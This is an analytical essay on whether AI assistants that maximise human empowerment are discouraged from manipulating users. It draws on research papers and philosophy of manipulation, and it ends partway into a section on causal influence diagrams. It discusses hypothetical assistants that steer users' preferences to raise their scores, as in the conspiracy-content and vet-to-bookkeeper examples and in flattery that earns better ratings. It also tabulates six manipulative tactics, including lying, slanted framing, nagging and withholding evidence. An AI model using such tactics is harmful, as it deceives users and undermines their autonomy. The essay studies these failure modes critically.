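# Manipulation by AI assistants that maximise human empowerment

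## What a capacity-based assistant measures

An AI assistant is a program that acts for a person or alongside one, for example by completing code, sharing control of a vehicle, clearing obstacles or talking through a decision. Its designers must give it an objective, which is a score that training or planning pushes up. Most designers score how well the assistant serves the person's preferences, which the assistant must first work out. Some researchers propose skipping that step by using a capacity-based objective, which scores what the person could bring about, whatever they want. The best-known objective of this type is empowerment, the maximum information, in bits, that a person's actions could carry about later states of the world.

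A conversation with an assistant may change what someone prefers or chooses without changing that capacity, since every option stays available. Such steering may or may not be manipulative. Whether a capacity-based objective gives an assistant any reason not to steer depends on what the score measures, which is easiest to understand from the problem that led designers to it.

### Why designers try to do without goals

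In the assistance game, a common formal model of help, a person and a machine work towards a shared reward that only the person knows. The machine infers the reward from the person's actions, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning.

Behaviour alone, however, does not identify a goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a reward function, which states what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting human policy, which is the probability that the person takes each available action in each situation. The paper proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function.

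A man who walks to work every day may enjoy walking and plan well. He may also hate walking and always choose the action he values least, since reversing both his values and his planner leaves his behaviour unchanged. Or he may value nothing and walk because his planner outputs walking regardless. Watching him for longer cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three fit his behaviour even if the observer knows his policy perfectly. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and the one without values is simpler than both.

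In practice, engineers add assumptions that have to come from outside the data, most often that people act in their own interest apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such methods perform well on many well-specified problems. But the usual assumption fails where people err systematically, for example through forgetfulness or inconsistency over time.

Goals also change, and the assistant may change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. It is unclear which request the assistant should honour. Worse, an assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health raises it more than encouraging good habits does.

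In a second example from the same paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy content, and showing it to him once scores −100 by his present values. The exposure changes his values so that he rates each further showing at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and for any run longer than two rounds the best plan is to change his values and keep showing him the content. An objective that adds up satisfaction as it occurs therefore directly rewards steering the user's preferences. A capacity-based objective is attractive partly because it has no satisfaction term for the assistant to inflate.

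An assistant's errors about a person's goal can also stop the person from reaching it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person boxed in at the centre of a grid by four heavy blocks, which only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the destination from the person's movements succeeded in every trial when it considered two candidate goals, including the true one. Success fell to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from the pair, and to 50 per cent when the assistant treated every cell as a candidate. The failures shared a pattern in which the assistant pushed a block onto the real destination and the person waited beside it, giving the assistant no further evidence.

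An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded every time, but it took 4.8 steps on average, compared with about 2.6 when an assistant choosing between two candidate goals inferred the right one. Du and colleagues conclude that inference is the better method when the possible goals are few and known, so the case for not inferring goals is strongest in open-ended settings.

The assistant could ask the person questions, but Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that these interrupt them and can make help feel like a burden.

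### Information, capacity and empowerment

The measure comes from communication theory, where a sender transmits a signal through a channel and a receiver reads the output. When an assistant uses the measure, the signal is the person's action A, the channel is the world, and the output is a later state S′.

Mutual information, written I(A; S′), is the average amount by which knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the later state S′. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Mutual information is zero if the action makes no difference to the later state, and equals the whole initial uncertainty if the action determines that state.

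The value depends on how often the sender uses each signal. Someone who nearly always takes the same action reveals little by taking it again. Channel capacity removes this dependence: it is the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions could achieve through the given channel. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. For an agent in situation s:

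E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here p(a) is a hypothetical distribution over actions, and the maximum runs over all such distributions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* that capacity depends only on the channel.

Suppose a person has three options, each certain to lead to a different outcome. The mutual information between choice and outcome is highest when each option has a probability of one third, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the person can reach.

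If all three options lead to the same outcome, the person can still choose among them, but their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has a hundred actions but perceives the same result after each one.

Capacity depends on how reliably a person's actions produce their results, as well as on the number of possible results. Two switches that always produce two different results give 1 bit. If each switch produces the other's result one time in ten, the capacity drops to about 0.53 bits, although both results remain possible.

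A change in the person's habits, by contrast, does not change the score. Someone with the three distinct options above might choose the first 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. The mutual information under those actual choices is 0.92 bits, but the empowerment is still 1.58 bits, because it is calculated using the probabilities that maximise mutual information instead of the person's own. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a paper on assistants among several people, gives the example of two agents in locked rooms and counts the one with a key as more empowered, even if that agent never opens the door.

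A designer who leaves goals out must still decide how far ahead to look and which states count as different. A score with a short horizon omits whatever an action makes possible later. To illustrate the choice of states, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, consider turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page matters, but different results if the feeling in the hands matters too. This choice matters more than it may seem for an assistant that talks with people, because the designer must decide whether the state includes what the person believes and wants.

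### From an agent's own drive to an assistant's objective

Klyubin and colleagues were thinking of organisms and robots that maximise their own empowerment. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money in the bank does for a person, so a general drive towards options might guide behaviour where no specific goal does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. For an assistant, the score measures the capacity of the human's channel instead of the agent's. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) have a robot choose actions that raise the capacity between a human's actions and that human's later perceptions. In one of their simulations, a laser blocks the human's way but doesn't harm the robot, and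 the human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam. Du and colleagues then used the idea in training and tested it with real users. They multiplied the human's empowerment by a chosen weight and added it to the assistant's existing general reward.

The study's 20 participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could not observe the flags' positions. Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of attempts when the copilot's training included the empowerment term and in 17 per cent when it did not. The copilot's reward also depended on landing in the right place, so the result supports empowerment as a supplement to a task reward more than as a complete objective. The term was also only a rough substitute for empowerment, measuring the spread of final positions over ten random continuations. When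 the term had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

Ellis and colleagues applied the approach to language models. Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time.

These experiments show that a capacity-based objective can produce useful help, but they offer little evidence about whether the assistant steers people's goals. The grid and the lander game fix the destination before the assistant acts, so the assistant could not change what the person was trying to reach. The coding study recorded which assistant people preferred, how many suggestions they accepted and how much accepted text they deleted. None of these measures whether a suggestion changed what the programmer intended to write.

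Researchers have since also varied the score. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses effective empowerment, which measures how much information the choices a person actually makes give about future states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a form of goal-based power, which adds up how reliably the person could attain each of many possible goals.

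### Options, policy and formation

An assistant's influence on a person can fall in three places, which everyday talk of "leaving people free to choose" tends to run together.

A person's options are the actions open to them and what each would lead to. A locked door or a broken switch changes these options. The human policy is how the person chooses among the options. Two people with the same options may have different policies, and one person's policy may change while their options stay the same. The formation of the policy is the process that produced it, which includes upbringing, experience, reflection, advice, advertising, and conversations with machines. Two people may have the same options and policy but differ in formation, if one reached a view by weighing the evidence and the other adopted it from someone who had concealed half of the evidence.

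Klyubin's formula refers directly only to the options. For a given situation s, the channel determines E(s). Neither the person's policy nor the process that formed it appears in the formula, which uses a maximum in place of the policy. This was an advantage for the original purpose of describing what a body and its surroundings make possible, whatever the creature does with them. An assistant is in a different position because its words can help form the person's policy.

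Mara, a hypothetical user, is deciding whether to sign for the family farm, which would settle her future, or wait, which would keep four careers open. While deciding, she talks with an assistant whose objective is her empowerment.

Her options are signing and waiting, along with everything that follows from each. Her policy is how likely she is to choose one or the other. That policy is shaped by her childhood on the farm, her parents' hopes, what she has read about the four careers, and whatever the assistant tells her this week. The assistant could change her options by finding a fifth career, or by letting the signing deadline pass without mentioning it. But it could also leave the contract and all four careers available, and change only how she sees the farm and the careers. As long as her capacity stays high, does the assistant have any reason not to shape what she wants?

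## Which influences count as manipulation

Suppose Mara's assistant favours waiting over signing. It could move her towards waiting by using a cue she never notices, framing true facts in a slanted way, giving her a false belief, or pressuring her. It could also give her sound arguments selected from one side, or candid advice. All six influences leave the contract and the four careers open to her. Few people would object to candid advice, but most would object to some of the others. Whether an objective discourages manipulation therefore depends partly on which influences count as manipulation, and philosophers have given several different answers.

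Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that the person has little real choice, while rational persuasion offers reasons that the person can weigh. Manipulation influences people by misusing their way of deciding. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts of this misuse into three rough groups, in which manipulation bypasses reason, tricks people or pressures them. Joseph Raz, whom Noggle quotes, held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On that description, manipulation acts on the human policy and how it forms.

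The six influences are all psychological, but in everyday usage manipulation also includes changing someone's situation. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) retells a case from Joel Rudinow in which a man called Smith asks to be admitted to a psychiatric clinic and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. He manipulated the police by changing what they believed, and the admitting officer by changing the situation. An assistant that silently let the deadline for Mara's contract pass would likewise be manipulating her situation.

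The two kinds overlap. Threatening to end a friendship affects the other person's feelings, but it also removes an option, because they can no longer refuse and keep the friend. "Pressure" among the six influences therefore means nagging, which removes no options.

### Influence that goes around reasoning

Bypassing is influence that works without engaging the target's reasoning. The standard example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, in which a message that nobody notices makes people buy a drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether such advertising works this way, but if it did, it would clearly be manipulation.

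Eric Cave describes a related technique, "motive manipulation", which influences a person through motives they are not conscious of, as distinct from their concerns, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something. In his example, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play waits until they are halfway to the theatre, then triggers a companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove. They turn back and miss the opening. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

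Bypassing in this strict sense leaves out too much to be a complete definition. The encyclopedia entry opens with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya convincing reasons to do what he wants. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. People ordinarily call these tactics manipulation, even though Tonya still thinks about what to do whichever one he uses.

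A weaker version requires only that the target be unaware of the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Their definition covers priming, framing effects and many cognitive biases, along with deception. It also directly explains why manipulation threatens autonomy. If autonomy requires us to reflect critically on what moves us, we cannot do so when we don't notice the influence.

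Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are harder for this view to explain, because their targets usually know what is being done to them. Some philosophers respond that manipulators hide their intentions rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they keep their intentions deniable. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the aim.

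A defender of the hidden-influence view could accept that these cases are not manipulation. A parent who knows about the nagging can weigh it like any other consideration, so the decision to give in is the parent's own. This position is consistent, but its drawback is that an assistant could wear Mara down evening after evening without manipulating her, as long as it did so openly.

Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may add no new information, an appeal to the Golden Rule may work more through feeling than fact, and a good suit is little evidence of how its wearer will perform in a job, but none of these is obviously manipulative. Treating some emotional appeals as rational avoids condemning them all, but it requires deciding which appeals are acceptable, which is close to the original problem.

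### Gorin's case against "bypass or subvert"

Many philosophers hold that manipulation must either bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. These capacities are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to judge options by one's own values, to adjust both to new information, and to act on the result. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) goes through the possible readings of this view and, for each, finds a case of manipulation that it misses.

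He uses an example called Election to argue against the claim that manipulators bypass reason altogether. Jones, a candidate who privately doubts religion, quotes Scripture to attract religious conservatives. Jones's plan depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

It seems natural to reply that Jones engages the voters' reasoning but subverts it. Subverting reasoning could mean actively interfering with it, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Gorin's Futile Treatment case is a counterexample to the idea that manipulation requires this kind of interference. Ms Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, insists on a treatment that Dr Rasmussin considers pointless and has already decided not to give her. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive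 it, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides that it is too risky. The doctor said nothing false and caused no panic, but he exploited a bias she already had.

Perhaps, then, a manipulator subverts reasoning by keeping it from doing its job, whether or not the manipulator created the obstacle. If the job is to serve the aims a person already has, this reading explains Futile Treatment, since Ms Jackson wants every chance of a longer life and the framing led her to turn one down. It does not explain Lucrative Suicide. Jacques is convinced that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, presents him with the strongest arguments he can find against God's existence. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. James exploited no bias, and Jacques's reasoning did its job, given what he believed and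 valued.

Gorin describes a doctor who uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient reach a decision that matches her own considered judgement, which her depression makes hard to act on. Gorin regards this as manipulation too, though not as wrong.

On the last reading, reasoning is meant to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. By that standard, Jacques's reasoning failed, because God's absence may not be a good reason to die, and James exploited the mistake. Gorin answers with two cases in which the reasons are good throughout. In Trust Me, someone gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will believe an outrageous lie they plan to tell you in two months, but they have to leave the country and never tell it. In Global Warming, a candidate called Green, who cares only about cutting emissions, adopts whatever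 other policies are popular and argues for them persuasively. She wins and pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the correct ones.

The people in both cases act on the good reasons they have, but Gorin still regards them as victims of manipulation. He concludes that even someone who uses only good reasons and sound arguments may be manipulating. Manipulators care about an argument's effects, and a good argument sometimes works better than a bad one.

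The two cases show that a person who gives a good argument can still be manipulating the listener. They show less clearly which part of the influence is manipulative. Each depends on something the target does not know, a planned lie in one and a candidate's real priority in the other. A critic could say that the concealment is manipulative but the arguments themselves are not.

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines concealment of this sort without any sinister plan behind it. Anna is defending a strongly pro-choice position on abortion to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would take as a reason for caution. She thinks he would be mistaken, so she avoids mentioning them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and it has five conditions:

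- The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a conclusion.
- The speaker believes that the conclusion is true and justified.
- The speaker knows of accurate information that the listener might treat as important evidence against it.
- The speaker deliberately withholds that information for fear that it would mislead the listener.
- The listener has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to do so.

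These conditions still let speakers be selective in ordinary ways. A speaker with little time may keep to the strongest points and skip what the listener already knows. Nobody expects a salesperson to present the case against buying. Doctors are harder to classify, because patients expect them to concentrate on the medical science but also to raise whatever matters for informed consent. An assistant that Mara consults about her future seems closer to the doctor than to the salesperson, unless it has told her that it will argue for one side.

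### Trickery and pressure

The second group of accounts begins with the idea of deception and extends it. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings.

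This explains why some influences count as manipulation even though they involve no concealment. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and tonight is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks to play on her sympathy, so that she will give his preference more weight than it should have. He isn't trying to change her belief about which restaurant he prefers, because she already knows.

The ideal settings are those that the influencer believes are right for the target. Noggle chose this standard partly to keep the parallel with lying, since a person who sincerely says something false is not a liar. The standard also means that people can always tell whether they themselves are manipulating. Under it, the same technique may be manipulative when one person uses it but not when another does. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener will give their suffering the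 weight it deserves, is not manipulating the listener. A racist who stirs up fears he sincerely thinks are warranted is not manipulating anyone either, although Noggle condemns him on other grounds.

Sincerity seems too easy a defence for an assistant. If the assistant believed that Mara should be very afraid of debt, it could frighten her away from the farm and would not count as manipulating her. Jason Hanna avoids this result by asking whether the induced state is objectively faulty, whatever the influencer believes. An observer could then judge the influence without knowing what the influencer believed, but would first have to decide how much fear is appropriate, and Noggle doubts that any objective standard exists for that.

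Accounts based on trickery also fit some familiar tactics poorly. A guilt trip may induce excessive guilt, but peer pressure and nagging need not involve any faulty belief or emotion. The third group of accounts is strongest here. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse, but finds that awkward and takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such cases as manipulation, and place them between persuasion and coercion.

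Most philosophers who describe manipulative pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Rudinow, for example, defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. A two-part definition like this covers more cases but leaves open what the parts have in common. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure makes them act against their better judgement. That may be true of someone who takes up smoking to satisfy friends, but it is less convincing for a parent who sensibly decides that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone.

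Others doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, none of which is necessary. On this view, influences form a continuum with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill advises people working on practical problems to identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is objectionable. This advice is useful for assessing an assistant, because testers can look for false statements or repeated nagging without first defining manipulation.

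### Carelessness, and machines without intentions

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that these accounts should focus on what manipulators fail to care about rather than what they intend. In one of his cases, a politician with no interest in the environment gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because he knows they care about it and will elect him. In another, a cafeteria manager places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Neither person is trying to give anyone faulty beliefs or emotions, so neither case fits the trickery account, but Klenk considers both manipulative.

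Both are negligent in Klenk's special sense. Manipulators do not base their choice of method on whether it reveals reasons to people, which means helping them recognise the reasons they have and act on them. Klenk sets two conditions for influence that is not manipulative. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the method does reveal them. Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating. The politician fails the first, since he would have used his speeches even if they had won votes without helping anyone to think.

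Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, as an argument can. The account still counts a lot of everyday behaviour as manipulation. Parents who just want a small child to put on a coat are manipulating the child, as are many lovers and, it seems, most people who dress up for an interview. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is harmless and that whether a given case is wrong depends on the context. Showing that an assistant manipulates people, in this sense, is therefore not enough to show that it is doing something wrong.

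The main attraction of defining manipulation as carelessness is that the influencer need not plan to lead anyone astray. Noggle's 1996 account requires such a plan, Belohrad's and Whitfield's require an intention to hide something, and Breakey's requires deliberate withholding. The hidden-influence definition refers only to what the target is aware of, although its defenders usually have a deliberate influencer in mind.

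Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that someone aims to get their way and is reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan is arguably manipulating them without consciously wishing to.

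Software makes it more pressing to decide whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever most increases some behaviour, such as buying a product. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could respond that manipulation needs no intention, or that it does and the algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate anyone. Some philosophers say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and others focus on whether the designer was careless in not taking steps to prevent such methods.

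Klenk's conditions can apply directly to the machine if "choosing" a method only means selecting it. An assistant that sends whichever message is expected to raise a score would send the same message even if it revealed no reason, as long as it raised the score. The assistant therefore fails the first condition, even when the message is true and helpful. This condition concerns what the assistant would have done in other circumstances, so an investigator can examine it without deciding whether the assistant has a mind. Klenk suggests modelling such choices causally but leaves that to future work.

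### Whether a preference's history matters

The influences discussed so far change single decisions. In Alfred Mele's case of Beth, which Gorin recounts, the influence changes what a person values. Beth is an academic whose dean wants her to work harder. He hires psychologists who find out what motivates her and then brainwash her, installing the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and erasing the values that had held her back.

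In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually means wholesale reprogramming of this sort, which philosophers typically think deprives the victim of free will. Few have explored whether Irving's guilt trips do the same on a smaller scale.

The new Beth weighs her options, acts on her values and feels no inner conflict. Mele compares her with Ann, a colleague who has the same values but developed them through her own reflection. The two women may differ only in how their policies formed. If autonomy depends only on how a person's present desires and values fit together, then Ann and Beth are equally autonomous. Mele thinks they are not, and concludes that the history of a value matters.

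In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman turns this thought into a test. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception and not suppressed by anything. The last requirement is there because brainwashers who can make someone love work can also make her approve of brainwashing.

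One objection to a strict historical condition is that it might disqualify ordinary childhoods along with Beth's treatment, since nobody chooses an upbringing. Mara's attachment to the farm, for example, began before she could assess it. Christman's milder test depends only on whether she would resist the process on reflection, and she might not. But her answer may be hard to establish, and it may depend on the values whose origin is in doubt. Philosophers who reject historical conditions prefer to ask whether a person can examine and revise her values now, however she came by them.

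### Whether unavoidable influence is harmless

Defenders of nudges, which are subtle and non-coercive influences meant to improve people's choices, sometimes argue that framing cannot be manipulative because nobody can avoid it. A doctor has to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both in some order. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Similarly, an assistant that lists four careers has to put one of them first.

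The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse what Jones did.

The story shows that inevitability alone is not an excuse. It doesn't show that every deliberate choice of framing is wrong, because Jones also obviously injures his rival, while a doctor who chooses the clearer of two presentations injures nobody. The argument from inevitability overlooks the basis of the choice. An assistant that has to list Mara's careers in some order can still choose between an order that helps her compare them and one that makes her less likely to sign.

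### Why manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong all things considered. More think it is wrong unless something about the situation cancels or outweighs the wrong. For example, an interrogator seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden. Philosophers also disagree about what makes manipulation wrong, which matters here because an AI assistant's objective could reflect one explanation and ignore the others.

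Harm is only part of why manipulation is wrong, though it is the most obvious part. Manipulators often leave their targets poorer or more dependent on them, but people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. If harm were the whole explanation, an assistant that tricked Mara into the better decision would have done nothing wrong.

Many people instead appeal to autonomy, holding that manipulation interferes with a person's control over her own life. But manipulation can also increase autonomy. A teacher might manipulate a student into taking a class that opens new careers and sharpens her critical reflection. Irving might use a manipulative tactic to keep Tonya from going back to an abusive partner whom she has autonomously decided to leave. It would still be better if he found another way, which suggests that some wrong remains even when the person ends up more autonomous. A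 defender of the autonomy view can answer that the tactic undermined Tonya's autonomy for a time but strengthened it overall. People also disagree about whether an assistant should promote autonomy over a lifetime or respect it in each conversation.

Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with manipulation. She argues that manipulators usually depend on their targets to make a choice, so they do not take the choice away. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since it is common in courtship. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, likewise argue that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence. One reply is that a false belief makes it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen, and that this is itself a loss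 of autonomy.

Breakey raises more specific objections to how Anna persuades Bob. Bob has not agreed to hear a filtered case, and the method would not work if he knew about it. Anna also replaces his judgement of the evidence with her own, on a matter that may affect how he lives. Even if her conclusion is true, his belief in it is fragile because he has not considered the facts that might overturn it. If she is wrong, her silence prevents him from correcting her. Breakey allows that rare emergencies might justify such silence, but not the ordinary wish to persuade someone of the truth.

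Another explanation is that manipulators treat people as things. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators see reasons as "causal levers", which matter for what they bring about rather than what they justify. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators use a person's own ability to respond to reasons to serve ends the manipulators have imposed. He applies this even to a manipulator who wants only what is good for the target, because the target is still not free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This explanation fits a well-meaning assistant better than one based on harm, and it also explains how sound arguments could wrong the person who hears them.

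Some philosophers deny that manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. Patricia Greenspan argues that it is wrong because it breaches the terms of a relationship. For an assistant, those terms would presumably include giving honest help. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. She then has to identify such a right in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, including cases like Mara's, where the assistant takes nothing from the user.

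### The six influences applied to Mara

In each case below, the assistant wants Mara to wait and cannot stop her from signing. Trickery and rational manipulation apply only to an influencer with beliefs and aims, so the verdicts assume that the assistant has both. They also assume that it chose the first five influences because they work.

| Influence | What the assistant does | Accounts on which this is manipulation |
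|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed cue | It shows faint pictures of distant cities behind the conversation whenever the farm comes up, and Mara never notices them. | Bypassing, hidden influence and carelessness. Trickery only if the assistant thinks the resulting desire conflicts with what she believes she has reason to do. |
| Slanted framing | It tells her that 3 in 10 farms like hers close within ten years, when it could have said that 7 in 10 survive. | Hidden influence and carelessness. Trickery if the assistant means the risk to weigh more with her than it thinks it should. |
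| False belief | It says that the farm lost money last year, although the accounts it has read show a profit. | Hidden influence, trickery and carelessness. Not strict bypassing, because she reasons from what it told her. |
| Pressure | It raises the decision every evening after she has asked it to stop, until she gives in. | Pressure and carelessness. Not hidden influence. Trickery only if giving in counts as a mistake. |
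| Selected sound arguments | It gives her four sound arguments for waiting and withholds a local survey in which most people who took over a family farm were glad they had. | Rational manipulation, hidden influence and carelessness. Trickery only if the assistant itself considers the survey relevant. |
| Candid advice | It recommends waiting, sets out the considerations on both sides that she would want to know, including the survey, and tells her how sure it is. | None, if it speaks this way because doing so helps her to see the reasons. Carelessness, if it does so only because candour works on her. |

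None of these verdicts depends on Mara's final decision. She might wait after candid advice or sign despite a lie, so an observer cannot detect manipulation by checking whether she chose well.

The carelessness account covers the most cases, but it is also the only one on which the candid advice might be manipulation. Two assistants could send Mara the same honest message even if only one of them would have lied had a lie been more effective. Nobody could tell from a transcript of that conversation which assistant had sent the message.

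## Whether a capacity score penalises or rewards steering

Mara's assistant could use any of the six influences to steer her towards waiting without changing the contract or the four careers. Whether a capacity-based objective gives it a reason to steer her, or a reason not to, depends on how the designers apply the score. If they calculate Klyubin's formula once, before Mara decides, the result is the same whatever she is inclined to do. But assistants that learn by trial and error usually learn from a running total of scores, and that total depends on what she chooses.

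### Why a single calculation ignores preferences

Klyubin's formula takes the maximum over hypothetical distributions of actions, so the result does not depend on how likely Mara is to sign. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the distribution that achieves the maximum as a device for scoring a state, "not a model of what the human will do".

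Suppose that the assistant changes only Mara's preferences. She becomes less likely to sign, but signing would still bring her the farm and waiting would still keep four careers open, so the channel and its capacity are unchanged. Empowerment depends only on the channel, W, and not on the human policy, π. Steering that changes π to π′ without altering W therefore cannot raise or lower empowerment. This invariance result is an original derivation that follows directly from the definition of channel capacity.

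Signing and waiting have different results, so the choice between them scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The score is still 1 bit if the assistant persuades Mara to wait, lowering her probability of signing from 0.7 to 0.1.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same effect and one has a different effect. If the agent chose each action with equal probability, its actions would carry less than a tenth of a bit of information about the result. Its empowerment is a full bit, because the calculation gives the odd action a probability of one half. The paper counts this as an advantage, since capacity detects a real choice that equal probabilities would hide. For an assistant that talks to people, the same calculation also means that an option someone has been persuaded almost never to take counts as much as one they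 are about to take.

The invariance result has two conditions. Changing Mara's preferences must not change what her actions lead to, as it would if her parents sold the farm after hearing that she had lost interest. The designer must also have left her preferences out of the states that the score covers.

### What indifference prevents

An assistant scored on how well it satisfies people's preferences can raise its score by changing those preferences, as the assistant did when it gave Bob a taste for conspiracy content. The incentive is strongest when what a person wants is hard to supply and something else they could be led to want is easy to supply.

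Suppose Mara wants to train as a vet. With the assistant's help, she would have a 0.3 probability of getting a place on a veterinary course and a 0.9 probability of getting one on a bookkeeping course. The assistant scores 1 if she ends up with what she wants at that point and 0 otherwise. Helping her with her current aim scores 0.3 on average, but first making her want to be a bookkeeper scores 0.9, three times as much.

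Changing her mind does not raise her empowerment, because both courses are as open to her as before. To raise it, the assistant would have to improve what her actions can achieve, for example by making an application to the veterinary course more likely to succeed. An assistant scored on empowerment therefore gains nothing from making people easier to please, which is an advantage over scoring it on satisfaction.

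But a score that doesn't reward steering may not penalise it either. In practice, something else usually decides between courses of action that earn the same empowerment. Du and colleagues, for instance, added their weighted empowerment term to a reward for landing the craft. Suppose that the other reward for Mara's assistant came from her ratings of each conversation, and that using flattery to talk her out of the farm earned better ratings than discussing it. The empowerment term would be the same either way, so flattery would earn more reward overall.

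Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and settled on 0.001, but no weight on empowerment can penalise influence that leaves a person's options unchanged, because the difference in empowerment is zero. A designer who adds empowerment to an engagement or approval score, hoping to restrain manipulation, will not restrain this kind of influence.

### Testing an objective for a control incentive

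Causal influence diagrams precisely distinguish having no reason against steering from having a reason to steer. Each diagram has a node for the decision, a node for the score (usually called the utility), and nodes for other relevant facts. Arrows show what affects what.

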